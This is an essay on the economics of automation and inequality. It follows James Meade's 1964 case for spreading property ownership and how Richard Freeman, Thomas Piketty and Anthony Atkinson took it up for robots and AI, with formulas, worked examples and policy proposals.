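# Who owns the robots: the revival of James Meade's argument in debates on AI and inequality

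## 1964: Meade's argument about automation and property

James Meade (1907–1995) was a British economist who headed the Economic Section of the Cabinet Office just after the Second World War and later held chairs at the London School of Economics and at Cambridge. He shared the 1977 Nobel prize in economics for work on international trade. In 1964 he argued that automation could send most of a rich country's output to the few people who own its property, and that the best answer was to change who owns that property. From 2014 other economists, including Richard Freeman and Anthony Atkinson, made much the same argument about robots and artificial intelligence.

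The argument depends on how national income is divided between the labour share, which people receive for work, and the capital share, which owners of property receive as profits, interest and rent. A shift from labour to capital does little harm if property is spread evenly, but if a few people own most of it, the shift makes them richer relative to everybody else.

### The two jobs of a wage

*Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (Meade, 1964), a short book that grew out of lectures in Stockholm, begins with the two functions of prices. A price guides how a thing is used, since buyers economise on what is expensive, and it helps to determine the seller's income. These functions can conflict badly for labour, because most people have little else to sell.

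For labour to be used efficiently, the wage has to match the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from employing a little more labour. If the wage is higher, employers turn away people whose work would have added something. But what a country has to share out depends on average output per worker, which can be far larger. In an invented example, a bakery's hundred workers and its ovens turn out 10,000 loaves a day, and one more worker would add only 30. The efficient wage is then about 30 loaves a day, so the workers take home 3,000 between them and the owner of the ovens keeps 7,000, even without a monopoly.

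Meade had met the problem in Mauritius, where he led a British mission in 1959 and 1960. *James Edward Meade*, the British Academy memoir by Atkinson and Weale (2000), describes the island as a strong influence on his thinking about automation. Sugar made up 99 per cent of its exports, and a few rich estate owners held most of the good land. The death rate had dropped from about 44 to 14 per thousand after malaria was eliminated, and Meade expected the workforce to grow by half within fifteen years. With so many workers and so little land, the efficient wage was very low, and in the extreme case zero, which would have left nearly all the island's income with a few "sugar barons". The unions had meanwhile pushed the sugar wage up by some 45 per cent in three years, which helped the workers who had jobs but gave the estates a reason to weed with imported herbicides instead of by hand.

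Mauritius then did much better than Meade had feared. Subramanian (2001), in *Mauritius*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, called the forecast "famously wrong". The economy grew by 5.9 per cent a year between 1973 and 1999, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality running from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.5 in 1962 to 0.37 in 1986–87. The anthropologist Patrick Neveling, in *Genealogies of a miracle*, disputes the view that Meade got Mauritius wrong, because the island's governments acted on the mission's recommendations during the 1960s and so prepared the ground for its export factories. The 1964 text partly supports Neveling, since Meade wrote in it that Mauritius must import raw materials and export manufactures, with cheap labour as its first advantage, which is roughly what happened. The episode does not refute Meade's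 reasoning about wages, but it shows that a low marginal product need not last.

### Automation and the top 5 per cent

In a rich country the clash is milder, and Meade thought it "possible, though not certain" that automation would sharpen it. He took automation to mean fast technical progress with a strong bias towards saving labour. Output per head would certainly rise on the new machines, but the marginal product of labour might not keep up, and at an efficient wage owners would then receive a growing share of output. If the new machines could not employ both the workers added by growth in the workforce and those whose old machines had worn out, the rest would have to find work on obsolete equipment or in domestic service, and real wages might have to fall. Meade thought the question of what everyone would do with their leisure was easier than the question of what to do when "practically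 the whole of the output goes to a few property owners".

How much this matters for inequality depends on who owns property and who earns well, and he put the relation into a formula:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the labour share, the part of all personal income that comes from earnings. For any group at the top of the income scale, p is its share of all property income, l its share of all earnings, and i its share of income from both sources combined. For the 5 per cent of the British population with the largest total incomes in 1959, p was 66 per cent and l was 17 per cent. At a labour share of 85 per cent, property brings this group 9.9 per cent of all personal income and work brings it 14.45 per cent, or about 24 per cent in total. If the labour share falls to 75 per cent, the total rises to about 29 per cent.

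Putting q = 25 per cent into Meade's formula, a case he did not calculate, gives the same group about 54 per cent of all income, with 49.5 points coming from property. The group's share grows this much without anyone in it buying more shares or working longer hours.

The 66 per cent measures something different from the 92 per cent given in the same book, which is the share of property income that went in 1959 to the 5 per cent of the population with the largest incomes from property. The formula ranks people by total income, so its top group includes some who earned a great deal but owned less property.

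All these figures are for incomes before tax, and Meade offered them as orders of magnitude. The tax returns behind them put property income at under 8 per cent of personal income because they omitted capital gains and much else. Adding back items such as undistributed profits raised it to about 16 per cent, which gives a labour share near 85 per cent. He also warned that counting education as earnings rather than as capital could mislead, because money invested in schooling made up 40 per cent of combined physical and educational capital in the United States in 1957. The largest assumption is that p and l stay constant while q falls. Automation that eliminated high salaries, or a boom that spread share ownership, would change p and l. The formula shows how much a given fall in the labour share would matter, but does not predict whether the share will fall.

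### Four responses

If widespread automation did come, Meade argued, Britain would turn into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", with a small workforce in very profitable automated industries and everyone else competing to serve a handful of multi-millionaires as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise, found it hideous, and considered four remedies.

The first was a trade union state, in which unions or the law hold wages above the efficient level. He granted that this might do little damage inside an automated industry. If each machine needs a fixed crew, a higher wage reduces profits but eliminates few jobs. Economists would say that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour, is low. Elsewhere, a higher wage would reduce employment. If the minimum wage covered only some trades, the people shut out would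 crowd into the rest and drive down wages there. If it covered every trade, some people would have no work. He preferred rationing hours to either outcome. Rationing would share out the unemployment more fairly, but it would stop people from doing work for one another that they wanted to do.

A welfare state avoids that trap, because wages can fall as low as efficiency requires while taxes on the rich top up the incomes of the poor. Meade had two objections to relying on it alone. In a heavily automated economy, the tax rates would have to be extremely steep and would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, though he admitted that economists disagreed about how much. A welfare state would also leave the distribution of property unchanged. A man with capital can defy an employer or an official because he can live for a time on what he owns. Redistributing income does not give that independence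 to a man without capital, who still depends on one or the other for each week's income.

Meade was therefore interested in a property-owning democracy, an economy in which private property is spread so widely that every citizen draws a substantial income from it. British Conservatives had used the phrase earlier, with less egalitarian aims. In Meade's version, investment trusts and insurance companies would pool many moderate holdings, so that ordinary owners could spread their risks and leave the choice of investments to specialists. Work would become more a matter of choice. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well, and people could act, paint or play sport for a modest living without needing a rich patron. O'Neill (2009), in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, explains that the American philosopher John Rawls later adopted the name and much of the content. Like Meade,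 Rawls wanted to spread capital before people enter the market, rather than only correct their incomes afterwards.

In the fourth possibility, a socialist state, the state owns the property and pays the profits to all citizens as an equal social dividend. This distributes income in the same way as equal private holdings would. Meade wanted some of each, mainly "to supplement rather than to replace" the welfare state.

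### Why fortunes grow at different speeds

Spreading property and keeping it spread are different problems, so he asked what makes one fortune outgrow another. Let K be a person's property, V the rate of return on it, E the person's earnings and S the fraction of total income saved. The property then grows each year at the rate

k = S(E + VK)/K

which is the same as SE/K + SV.

Earnings reduce the inequality between fortunes, at least at the extremes. Any saving out of wages is large relative to a very small fortune, whereas a multi-millionaire's earnings are negligible relative to their property, so their fortune grows at roughly the saving rate multiplied by the rate of return. Differences in the rate of return increase inequality, because large owners in Britain got better advice and could spread their risks, and so earned more on each pound. The saving rate can have either effect, since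 people with high incomes can save a larger fraction, but people who already own a lot have less need to.

In an invented example, a clerk earns £1,000 a year, owns £1,000 of property, saves 5 per cent of his income and gets a 3 per cent return. His property grows by about 5 per cent a year. A millionaire who lives off a 6 per cent return and saves two-fifths of it grows richer by 2.4 per cent a year, so the clerk is catching up in relative terms. But once the clerk owns £5,000, with everything else unchanged, his property grows by only 1.15 per cent a year and the relative gap widens again.

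In an appendix Meade modelled how property accumulates over time. He assumed that people save a fraction S of their income above subsistence, less a fraction θ of the property they already hold, and that wages grow at a rate w. If w is greater than SV − θ, where V is the rate of return on property, people with the same saving habits and opportunities end up with fortunes in proportion to their earning power, whatever they started with. If w is smaller, income from property grows without limit relative to income from work, and the advantage of starting with more property never disappears. Meade thought the first case very likely, provided that the labour share stays fairly constant. Automation of the kind he feared would break that condition, though he did not make the connection.

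If people married at random, each generation would break up the largest inheritances, because the heir to the biggest fortune must marry someone with less. In practice the rich mostly marry the rich, so this happens less. Luck in schools, trades and investments also affects how wealth is distributed, and Meade acknowledged that economists knew very little about the combined effect of all these forces.

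### Taxes and public ownership

Meade preferred to tax large fortunes with an annual, progressive tax on their total value. Unlike a tax on investment income, which falls hardest on people who put their money into risky ventures that pay well, this tax falls equally on money left idle. It would still reduce saving by the rich, which he partly intended, so small savers or the government would have to save more.

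Meade found British death duties almost useless for equalising wealth. Rates ran up to 80 per cent on estates above £1,000,000, but owners could avoid the tax by giving their wealth away before they died, and nothing in it encouraged them to leave their wealth to many people rather than one. He proposed taxing gifts and bequests alike, keeping a register of all that each person received in this way over a lifetime, and raising the rate as that total grew. A rich man could then cut the tax bill by leaving moderate sums to people who had inherited little. Meade conceded that taxing heirs according to their existing wealth would equalise more, but it would penalise an heir who had saved from his own earnings.

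Alongside these taxes, Meade wanted to help small owners through investment trusts, profit-sharing and employee share schemes, and the purchase of council houses by instalments. He also wanted better schooling, but he thought that selecting the most able students for university might eventually concentrate both earnings and property in their hands.

In the public half of his programme, Meade distinguished between the property the state managed and the property it owned net of its debts. In the early 1960s, public authorities managed about £21,000 million of Britain's £50,000 million of real property, or 42 per cent. But they owed £28,000 million to private holders of the national debt, so the state's net share was minus 14 per cent. Meade called this an "anti-Socialist State", despite its nationalised industries. He rejected a single large levy on capital because owners would expect another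 and stop accumulating. Instead, he proposed annual budget surpluses, funded mainly by the wealth tax, to pay off debt or buy income-earning assets. The state would not need to manage the businesses in which it held stakes. This comes close to what is now called a sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares and other assets for the public. Later in his career, Meade set the target at half of all national assets, according to the political theorist Stuart White in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*.

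Meade did not want the state to own everything, since private property gives people security and independence. Nor could the government issue a million pounds of debt to each citizen, because the tax needed to pay the interest would take almost all of every extra pound earned. He thought the optimum lay somewhere between these extremes but admitted he could not locate it. He had only "a hunch" that Britain should move towards more public ownership.

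The book closes with a six-point programme, and its last point is eugenic. Meade wanted to lower the relative fertility of people with low earning capacity, through free access to contraception for all and heavier taxes on high earners without children. He ruled out compulsion. An archive catalogue, AIM25's *MEADE, James Edward, 1907-1995, economist*, lists him as treasurer of the British Eugenics Society from 1963 to 1966. The case for spreading property does not depend on this proposal, and he said he would not advocate such measures merely to equalise ownership.

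The practical obstacle that worried Meade most was that able and enterprising people might leave a country that limited the largest fortunes for one that did not. He accepted that this could force a single country to go more slowly. He hoped the liberal countries would proceed at roughly the same pace, because otherwise governments might restrict movement across their borders.

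## 2014 to 2018: Freeman on who owns the robots

Fifty years after Meade's book, the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman made a similar argument in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (Freeman, 2014), a short article for the policy series IZA World of Labor. He used "robots" to mean any machine or program, including AI, that is a good substitute for human work. He argued that whatever skills robots replace and however fast they improve, their effect on most people depends above all on who owns them. He revised the article in May 2015 and developed the argument in a magazine essay in 2016 and a longer paper in 2018.

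### Plenty of work, perhaps at worse pay

Freeman did not expect robots to leave people without work, because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers do best to specialise in what they are relatively good at, even if somebody else is better at everything. In his 2016 Harvard Magazine essay, *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, he imagined a robot twice as efficient as a person at driving but only 50 per cent more efficient at picking blueberries. If a person can drive one trip or fill one basket in an hour, the robot can drive two trips or fill one and a half baskets. The robot therefore gives up one and a third trips for each basket it fills, while the person gives up only one, so the robot should drive and the person should pick. The person still has a job, but the theory does not guarantee that it pays as well as driving did.

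Freeman's 2015 revision of *Who owns the robots rules the world* added an "iron law" of pay, which holds that the better machines become at a person's work, the more they push down that person's wage, and that once a machine can do a task more cheaply, it will eventually take over the task unless people accept lower pay.

The main counter-argument came from Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of AI. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon argued that workers gain from new technology as long as the supply of labour is less elastic than the supply of capital, meaning that it responds less to a higher price. Firms can build more machines at roughly the same cost, but they cannot build more workers, so progress bids up wages. In the version given in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on an economics blog, an economy makes a single good with a price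 of 1, and competition keeps that price equal to the cost:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Here a is the labour and b is the capital needed to produce one unit of output, w is the wage, and r is the interest rate. If r stays constant and an invention reduces a or b, w has to rise.

Suppose a unit of output takes half an hour of work and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Capital then costs 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for labour, or a wage of 1.16 an hour. An automated method needs only a quarter of an hour but 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage it would cost 0.92, so firms adopt it, and if the interest rate stays at 5 per cent, the wage rises to 1.48. Simon allowed one exception, in which the new methods need so much capital that it becomes scarce and interest rates jump. With an interest rate of 25 per cent, the wage in this example falls to 1.00.

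Even without that exception, labour's share of the price falls from 58 to 37 per cent while hourly pay rises. Simon's result is therefore compatible with a large shift of income towards owners. Freeman accepted that history fitted Simon's model, since real wages had trended upwards while the return on capital stayed roughly constant. But he objected that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owned the machines. The assumption about capital has since been questioned too. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that Simon's result no longer held when he and two colleagues made the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic.

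### The robot that earns your pay

Freeman isolated the effect of ownership by asking readers to imagine a robot that could do their job and earn exactly what they earned. If you owned the robot, you would keep your income and be free to spend your time as you liked, including on other work. If somebody else owned it, the robot would be just as productive, but the owner would collect your old wage and you would be looking for a new job at lower pay.

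His real-world example was the recorded university course. A video lecture costs almost nothing to copy, so a university could replace its calculus lecturers with one very good recording and rehire some of them, at reduced pay, to run discussion sections and mark exams. The lecturers would gain directly only if they had rights over the use of the technology in their courses, or shares in the company that made the video. The second condition is a problem for Freeman's remedy because the company that makes the video may not be the lecturers' employer.

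Freeman used figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as evidence that income was already moving towards owners. The labour share of income fell in 26 of 30 member countries between 1990 and 2009, including the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. He conceded that the size of the fall depended on the method. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found a bigger drop than the Department of Commerce, and the OECD's estimate differed from both. Self-employment complicates the calculation, as does the public sector, where productivity is hard to measure.

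These figures do not show that robots caused the fall. Freeman pointed out that economists have no independent measure of technological change, and that trade, immigration and weaker unions had also contributed to inequality. Rich countries all have access to the same technology, yet inequality is higher where unions and welfare states are weak, as in the United States.

### Why employee ownership

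Freeman set aside unions and redistribution as politically unlikely, although that last observation might seem to favour them. Unions had become almost irrelevant in parts of the private sector, and tight budgets and ageing populations limited what welfare states could do. He admitted that politics can change in short, sharp spurts. Meade's objections to relying on taxes alone would still apply under a government keen to redistribute.

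Freeman wanted workers to earn a substantial part of their income from capital. They could hold it through pension or mutual funds, but he preferred employee ownership, which gives workers a stake in their own firm through share trusts, stock options, discounted shares or profit-sharing. He believed this would also raise output, because people with a stake work "harder and smarter". He gave John Lewis in Britain, Mondragon in Spain and Google as examples.

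The evidence suggests that employee ownership improves firm performance slightly. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, cited a British study that found a gain of about 2.5 per cent in value added per worker. He also cited a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and firm performance, which accounts for less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the variation between firms. Douglas Kruse, a frequent co-author of Freeman's, reviewed the wider research in *Does employee ownership improve performance?* (2022). He found that the positive link generally survives when researchers compare firms before and after adoption, but noted that nobody had run a true field experiment on employee ownership. Freeman expected smaller gains from firms that adopted employee ownership only for a tax break.

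Economists have also worried about free-riding, since a worker who is one of a thousand equal owners receives only a thousandth of the extra profit from working harder. Kruse describes a study of more than 40,000 workers in which those with company stock or other group incentives were more likely to say they would act if a colleague was slacking.

### How far the American schemes reach

Since 1974, the United States has given tax breaks to Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs), retirement trusts that hold company shares for employees, usually without the employees paying for them. Freeman estimated that about 11 million workers were in firms with these plans, and that roughly half of American employees received some pay through profit-sharing, options or stock. His 2018 paper reported that about 45 per cent of private-sector workers had some such arrangement in 2014, but only 19.5 per cent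 owned company stock. Profit-sharing, which gives workers income but not an asset they can keep, was more common, at 35.8 per cent.

The reach of ESOPs has hardly changed since. According to the National Center for Employee Ownership's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026), the plans had 11.0 million active participants in 2023, up from 10.8 million in 2015. They held more than $2 trillion, but only $398 billion of it was stock in the employer. Blasi and Kruse (2025), in *Employee Ownership and ESOPs*, estimate that about 25 million people, or 18 per cent of employees, had some stake in their firm in 2022. In listed companies, ESOPs typically own less than 2 per cent of the shares.

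Most of these stakes are small. Blasi and Kruse (2024) report in *Federal Data/Datasets on Employee Share Ownership* that American families with employer stock held an average of $119,628 of it in 2022, but the median was $5,000. At a 5 per cent return, the median family would receive $250 a year. The schemes also favour higher earners. Among ESOP members, the top third of earners had average holdings of $148,000 and the bottom third $20,000, according to the Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing's *Employee Ownership Plans According to Earnings Gender and Race* (2025). Few low earners work at ESOP companies, where only 5 per cent of employees earn less than $25,000 a year.

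### Job and savings in one firm

A worker who owns shares in an employer can lose a job and savings at the same time. Freeman cited an estimate that people with ordinary attitudes to risk should keep no more than 10 to 15 per cent of their assets in their employer. In *Do Employee Share Owners Face Too Much Financial Risk?*, Weltmann, Castellano and colleagues found that one in six families that held employer stock in 2016 exceeded 15 per cent. Freeman replied that many ESOP firms offer a separate pension plan, and that employee-owners lose their jobs less often. In surveys between 2002 and 2014, an average of 2.3 per cent of employee-owners reported a layoff, compared with 9.9 per cent of workers in firms with no employee ownership.

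The risk looks modest for most of today's employee-owners, partly because they own so little. To draw $10,000 a year at a 5 per cent return, a worker needs $200,000 of stock. Keeping that stock within 15 per cent of the worker's total assets requires assets of more than $1.3 million. An ordinary worker therefore cannot safely hold enough stock in one firm to replace much of a wage.

Automation makes matters worse. As Blasi and Kruse explain, ESOP members receive the market value of their shares when they leave the firm. A worker replaced by a machine therefore stops being an owner at about the time the machine starts to generate profits. The payment makes up for this only if the share price already reflects those future profits. People who never worked for such a firm, including public employees, carers and the long-term unemployed, get nothing. A company that automates almost everything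 may be very profitable but have hardly any employees to share the profits with.

### The 2018 paper

By 2018 Freeman had accepted that employee ownership alone would not be enough. He estimated in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* that extending it more widely might add about 5 per cent to median income, which would not make up for stagnant or falling wages. He built the paper around three "laws of robo-economics":

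1. Robots will become better substitutes for human workers over time.
2. Technology will make these robots cheaper, which will drive down wages in the work they compete for.
3. The effect of the technology on incomes depends on who owns it.

The first law means a rising elasticity of substitution, and Freeman gave the formula that connects this to jobs. The elasticity of demand for labour, which measures how strongly employers react to a change in wages, is

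aη + (1 − a)σ

where a is labour's share of costs, η is the elasticity of demand for the product and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With a at 0.6 and η at 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 raises the total from 0.8 to 1.4. A 10 per cent pay rise would then reduce the demand for labour by about 14 per cent instead of 8. This gives an economic reason to doubt that unions could protect incomes, in addition to Freeman's political one.

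Freeman also had a stronger answer to Simon. A machine that substitutes perfectly for a person adds to the supply of labour just as another worker would, and so lowers wages. Simon's result depended on labour being scarce, but firms could make any number of these machines. Freeman's second law, however, weakens his thought experiment. If robots keep getting cheaper, the robot that does your job will not keep earning your old wage, so a broad holding of capital is safer than owning your own replacement.

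Simon had dismissed the "bogeyman of automation" in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, and Freeman conceded that the economic data of 2018 still gave little cause for alarm. American output per worker had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 2000. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that each extra industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced employment and wages in the surrounding area, while a study of 17 countries found higher wages and no overall effect on employment. Freeman gave more weight to how quickly AI was improving.

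To reach people outside employee-owned firms, Freeman added pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds. Pension funds already owned a little over 35 per cent of American shares, but that proportion had stopped growing, and people can draw on a pension only after they retire. Sovereign wealth funds can pay people before then. Alaska's fund, built on oil revenue, pays every resident a yearly dividend, which has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008. Research on the dividend found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work.

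Freeman left open how a country without oil would pay for such a fund, though he suggested finding a way to earn money from publicly funded research. Public funds are also subject to the same politics that made him doubt redistribution. In 2016, for example, Alaska's governor vetoed half the money for the dividend to reduce a budget deficit.

### Freeman and Meade

Freeman's remedy was much closer to Meade's in 2018 than in 2014, but he did not cite Meade. Meade does not appear in the text or printed reference lists of the 2014 and 2015 versions, in the Harvard Magazine essay, or in the references and notes of the 2018 paper. Freeman drew instead on Simon and on his own research with Kruse and Joseph Blasi into American firms. As far as these texts show, he restated Meade's argument independently, though they do not show whether he had read Meade.

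Meade and Freeman agreed that efficient markets could leave most of the gains from automation with a few owners. Meade's programme relied on taxing large fortunes and inheritances, and employee share schemes were a minor part of it. Freeman proposed neither tax. He wanted to leave existing fortunes alone and give workers new stakes, mostly with the help of tax breaks. He also had little to say about how ownership would stay spread out. He noted that many workers sell their shares or cash in their options quickly, which reduces their risk but also lets people with more savings buy the capital.

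## 2014 and 2015: Atkinson, Piketty and the return to Meade

Freeman's article appeared in 2014, as did the English edition of *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a bestselling history of income and wealth by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Unlike Freeman, Piketty named Meade. In *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution*, the political philosopher Martin O'Neill (2015) pointed to a note in which Piketty described himself as "following in the footsteps" of Meade and Anthony Atkinson. Atkinson, a British economist, had been Meade's student and had worked with Piketty on the history of top incomes. He soon published an article and a book on how to reduce inequality.

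### Piketty's version of the problem

Piketty was more interested in how wealth accumulates than in how machines replace workers. Capital's share of national income equals the rate of return on capital multiplied by the value of all capital, measured in years of national income. In *Philosophy and Public Policy after Piketty*, O'Neill (2017) gives the example of a 5 per cent return, where the share is 15 per cent if capital is worth three years' income, roughly the European level just after the Second World War, and 30 per cent if it is worth six years' income, as in the early twentieth century.

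Wealth inequality depends partly on the gap between the rate of return, r, and the growth rate of the economy, g. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, explained that if r is 5 per cent and g is 1 per cent, a family needs to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income for its fortune to grow as fast as the economy. Meade had used similar arithmetic in his appendix, and in his worse case property income outgrew wages without limit. Piketty added luck, such as failed investments and large families, which reduces some fortunes and keeps inequality finite. But the level of inequality is still very sensitive to the gap. In simple simulations, widening it from 2 to 3 percentage points raised the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth from about 20–30 per cent to 50–60 per cent.

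O'Neill argued that Meade's Brave New Capitalists' Paradise was the same danger as Piketty's return to the Belle Époque, the decades before 1914 when inherited fortunes dominated Europe. He concluded from Piketty's data that inequality was as bad as Meade had feared.

The data support Meade better on the concentration of wealth than on automation. Piketty attributed most of the rise in top American incomes between 1980 and 2010 to earnings, including managers' pay. He accepted that robots could in principle explain the rising capital share, since in the simplest model the share rises with the capital stock only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. But he preferred to explain it by property prices, energy and bargaining power. Other economists have since disputed his account of the past.

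Piketty's best-known proposal was a progressive global tax on wealth, while Meade wanted to change who owned property as well as tax it. When Pearce and O'Neill put this to Piketty in *Juncture interview* in 2014, he replied that he had probably put too much emphasis on taxation and said too little about new forms of property, which could be "for volume two". He repeated the admission in 2016. In his view, taxes and ownership reforms depend on each other, because a wealth tax obliges owners to disclose what they hold, and workers cannot take part in running a firm without that information.

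### A model with robots in it

Atkinson gave robots a larger role. Atkinson (2014), in *After Piketty?*, adapted a model from the American economist Lawrence Summers in which capital has two uses. Some of it, K1, is ordinary equipment, and the rest, K2, does work that people would otherwise do. Output is

F(K1, AL + BK2)

Here L is the number of workers, A is the amount of work each does, and B is the amount of work each unit of robot capital does. F gives the output a country can produce from its equipment and the total work done.

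A unit of work costs w/A if a person does it and r/B if a robot does it, where w is the wage and r is the return on capital. While capital is scarce, the wage is low relative to the return, so people are cheaper and nobody uses robots. As capital accumulates, the wage rises and the return falls, until w/r reaches A/B and robots and people cost the same. The wage then can't rise any further relative to the return, because firms would replace workers with robots.

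From then on, w/r is fixed at A/B. Workers receive wL in total and owners receive rK, where K is all capital of both kinds, so the labour share divided by the capital share equals (A/B)/(K/L). If A/B is 2 and there are four units of capital per worker, wages are half of capital income and the labour share is one third. With eight units per worker, wages are a quarter of capital income and the labour share is one fifth.

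In an invented example of what happens to pay, A is 2, B is 1, and output is the square root of equipment multiplied by work.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Owners' income per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | one half |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | one half |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | one third |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | one fifth |

Firms start to use robots once there are more than two units of capital per worker. Until then, workers receive half of a growing output. After that, output per worker rises from 2 to 5 and owners receive the whole increase. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and work is one in this example, so without robots the shares would never change. Atkinson therefore gets his result without the high elasticity that Piketty's simplest model required.

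### Steering technology

In this model, better robots are a greater threat to workers than more robots. If B doubles in the last row of the table, output per worker rises from 5 to 6.4 but the wage falls from 1 to 0.7, so owners receive 5.7 per worker instead of 4. If A doubles instead, making people more productive, output rises to 6 and the wage to 2, and owners still receive 4. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to pay for better robots.

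Atkinson concluded that governments should not treat A/B as beyond their control. He expected firms acting only in their owners' interests to favour replacing workers, partly to avoid future industrial disputes. But governments pay for much of the underlying research, so they can ask for something different. In *How to Spread the Wealth* (Atkinson, 2015), an essay for Foreign Affairs, he suggested moving research money from driverless cars to technology that helps old people stay in their homes, which would increase the demand for carers. He also argued that markets undervalue human contact. A drone could deliver a hot meal to a housebound person, but for many old people the visit is an essential part of the service.

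This went beyond Meade, whose four responses all took the technology as given. It is hard to assess, because Atkinson did not estimate in his article how far research policy could shift A/B, and one country's research budget has little effect on robots that firms develop elsewhere.

Atkinson also proposed a living wage, although Meade had rejected high minimum wages because they would leave some people without work. Atkinson expected critics to object that robots would replace workers faster, so he also proposed guaranteeing a public job at that wage to anyone who wanted one.

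### How far Atkinson drew on Meade

Atkinson knew Meade's argument well, since he had co-written the British Academy memoir that traced it back to Mauritius. Yet his *After Piketty?* does not mention Meade in its text or bibliography. Atkinson wrote there of a "central distributional dilemma", meaning that the benefits of growth increasingly go to profits. Meade had used similar words, but two economists working on the same problem could easily arrive at them separately.

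The debt to Meade is clearer in Atkinson's book, *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015). According to a 2015 review for the RSA, a British society that works on social policy, Atkinson took from Meade the idea of dispersing capital ownership through a sovereign wealth fund. Piketty also thought the book showed how to pursue "Meade's line of thought" in the twenty-first century, and mentioned its proposals for a capital endowment and public property funds.

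Atkinson's lectures give a different impression. In his slides for a talk, also called *Inequality*, at the London School of Economics in April 2015, he listed Meade as a supporter of a citizen's income and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, as the supporter of a wealth fund. In his slides for a Swedish trade union meeting that November, he replaced Meade with the American economists James Tobin and Milton Friedman. Atkinson was showing his audiences that the proposals had respectable backers, so these lists are weak evidence of where he got his ideas.

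Atkinson asked "who owns the robots" in the Foreign Affairs essay and answered that the state should own some of them. He credited the phrase to Laura Tyson, a former chair of the US President's Council of Economic Advisers, and mentioned neither Meade nor Freeman.

### Savings, inheritances and a public fund

Atkinson had some evidence that ownership can spread. Between 1945 and the late 1970s, the richest 1 per cent's share of personal wealth fell from 38 to 17 per cent in Sweden, from 33 to 22 per cent in France and by about 20 percentage points in Britain. But much of the British fall came from the growth of home ownership, which gives people some security but no share in the profits of an automated firm.

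Three of the fifteen proposals in Atkinson's book deal directly with who owns capital. One is a government savings bond with a guaranteed return above inflation and a limit on how much each person can hold. Meade had observed that large owners earn more on each pound, and Piketty found the same. Piketty told Pearce and O'Neill that a very large portfolio could return 7 or 8 per cent, while people with £100,000 could hardly match inflation. Atkinson trusted investment funds less than Meade did, because the financial industry takes the difference between what capital earns and what savers receive, and shares it very unequally. He therefore wanted the state to compete with the funds. But a bond that pays slightly more than inflation would protect small savers without giving them much of the profit from automation.

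The second proposal is a capital endowment, or minimum inheritance, for everyone at adulthood. The idea goes back to Thomas Paine, who in 1797 proposed paying each person £15, about half a farm labourer's annual earnings, at 21. Britain had a small version from 2005, when the government began paying into a savings account for each child, but the coalition government elected in 2010 abandoned it. Atkinson thought that many worries about inheritance would disappear if everyone inherited the same amount.

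Atkinson planned to pay for the endowment with a progressive tax on all the gifts and bequests a person receives over a lifetime. This is essentially Meade's tax, but Atkinson would reserve the revenue for the endowment so that people with no rich relatives would inherit something too. The tax would have to raise far more than Britain's existing inheritance tax, which in 2012–13 brought in only 2 per cent as much as income tax, down from 9 per cent fifty years earlier.

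The third proposal is a public Investment Authority to run a sovereign wealth fund. Atkinson complained that politicians watch the national debt and ignore what the state owns. According to Atkinson, the British state's net worth was negative when Meade was writing, rose to about three-quarters of a year's national income by 1979, and had fallen to almost nothing by 1997, after the privatisations of the 1980s. The American government's net worth fell from about two-thirds of national income in the early 1980s to below zero. A public fund could shrink in the same way, since one government can sell what its predecessors took decades to build up.

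Atkinson's fund would buy minority stakes, including shares in firms that profit from automation. He argued that the public deserved some of these profits because it had paid for much of the research. The income would help finance public spending, whereas Meade had considered paying it out as an equal dividend. As in Meade's plan, the state would first have to run budget surpluses, which means higher taxes. The fund would also have to be very large, since one worth three-quarters of national income and earning 5 per cent would bring in just under 4 per cent of national income a year, while private owners might receive 30 per cent or more.

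### Owning wealth and controlling capital

Atkinson distinguished between owning wealth and having a say over capital. A person with a retirement fund benefits from the dividends on its shares but has no influence over the companies. He wrote that wealth had become much more evenly spread over the previous century without a matching spread of economic power.

Because specialists would run Meade's investment trusts, small owners would gain independence but no say in what firms do, including whether they automate. Atkinson's fund has a similar limit, since he ruled out controlling stakes.

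Atkinson looked elsewhere for control. He wanted laws that put unions on level terms with employers, a Social and Economic Council that included unions and other groups, and a competition policy that considered who gains and who loses. The RSA's reviewer found some of this outdated and thought Atkinson had neglected employee ownership, Freeman's preferred remedy. Workers might, for example, earn a right to part of the firm through length of service. Both Atkinson's approach and employee ownership weaken as firms employ fewer people, so a public fund that used its votes might matter more than Atkinson allowed.

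### Objections and replies

The RSA's reviewer treated £10,000 as Atkinson's own figure for the endowment, but the economist Daniel Finn reported in *Inequality*, his 2016 review for Commonweal, that Atkinson set no amount and only cited other people's proposals of £10,000 and $80,000. Another review, Danny Reviews' *Inequality*, called the plan timid because a family that could fill a child's tax-free savings account every year would get a larger subsidy from the existing system.

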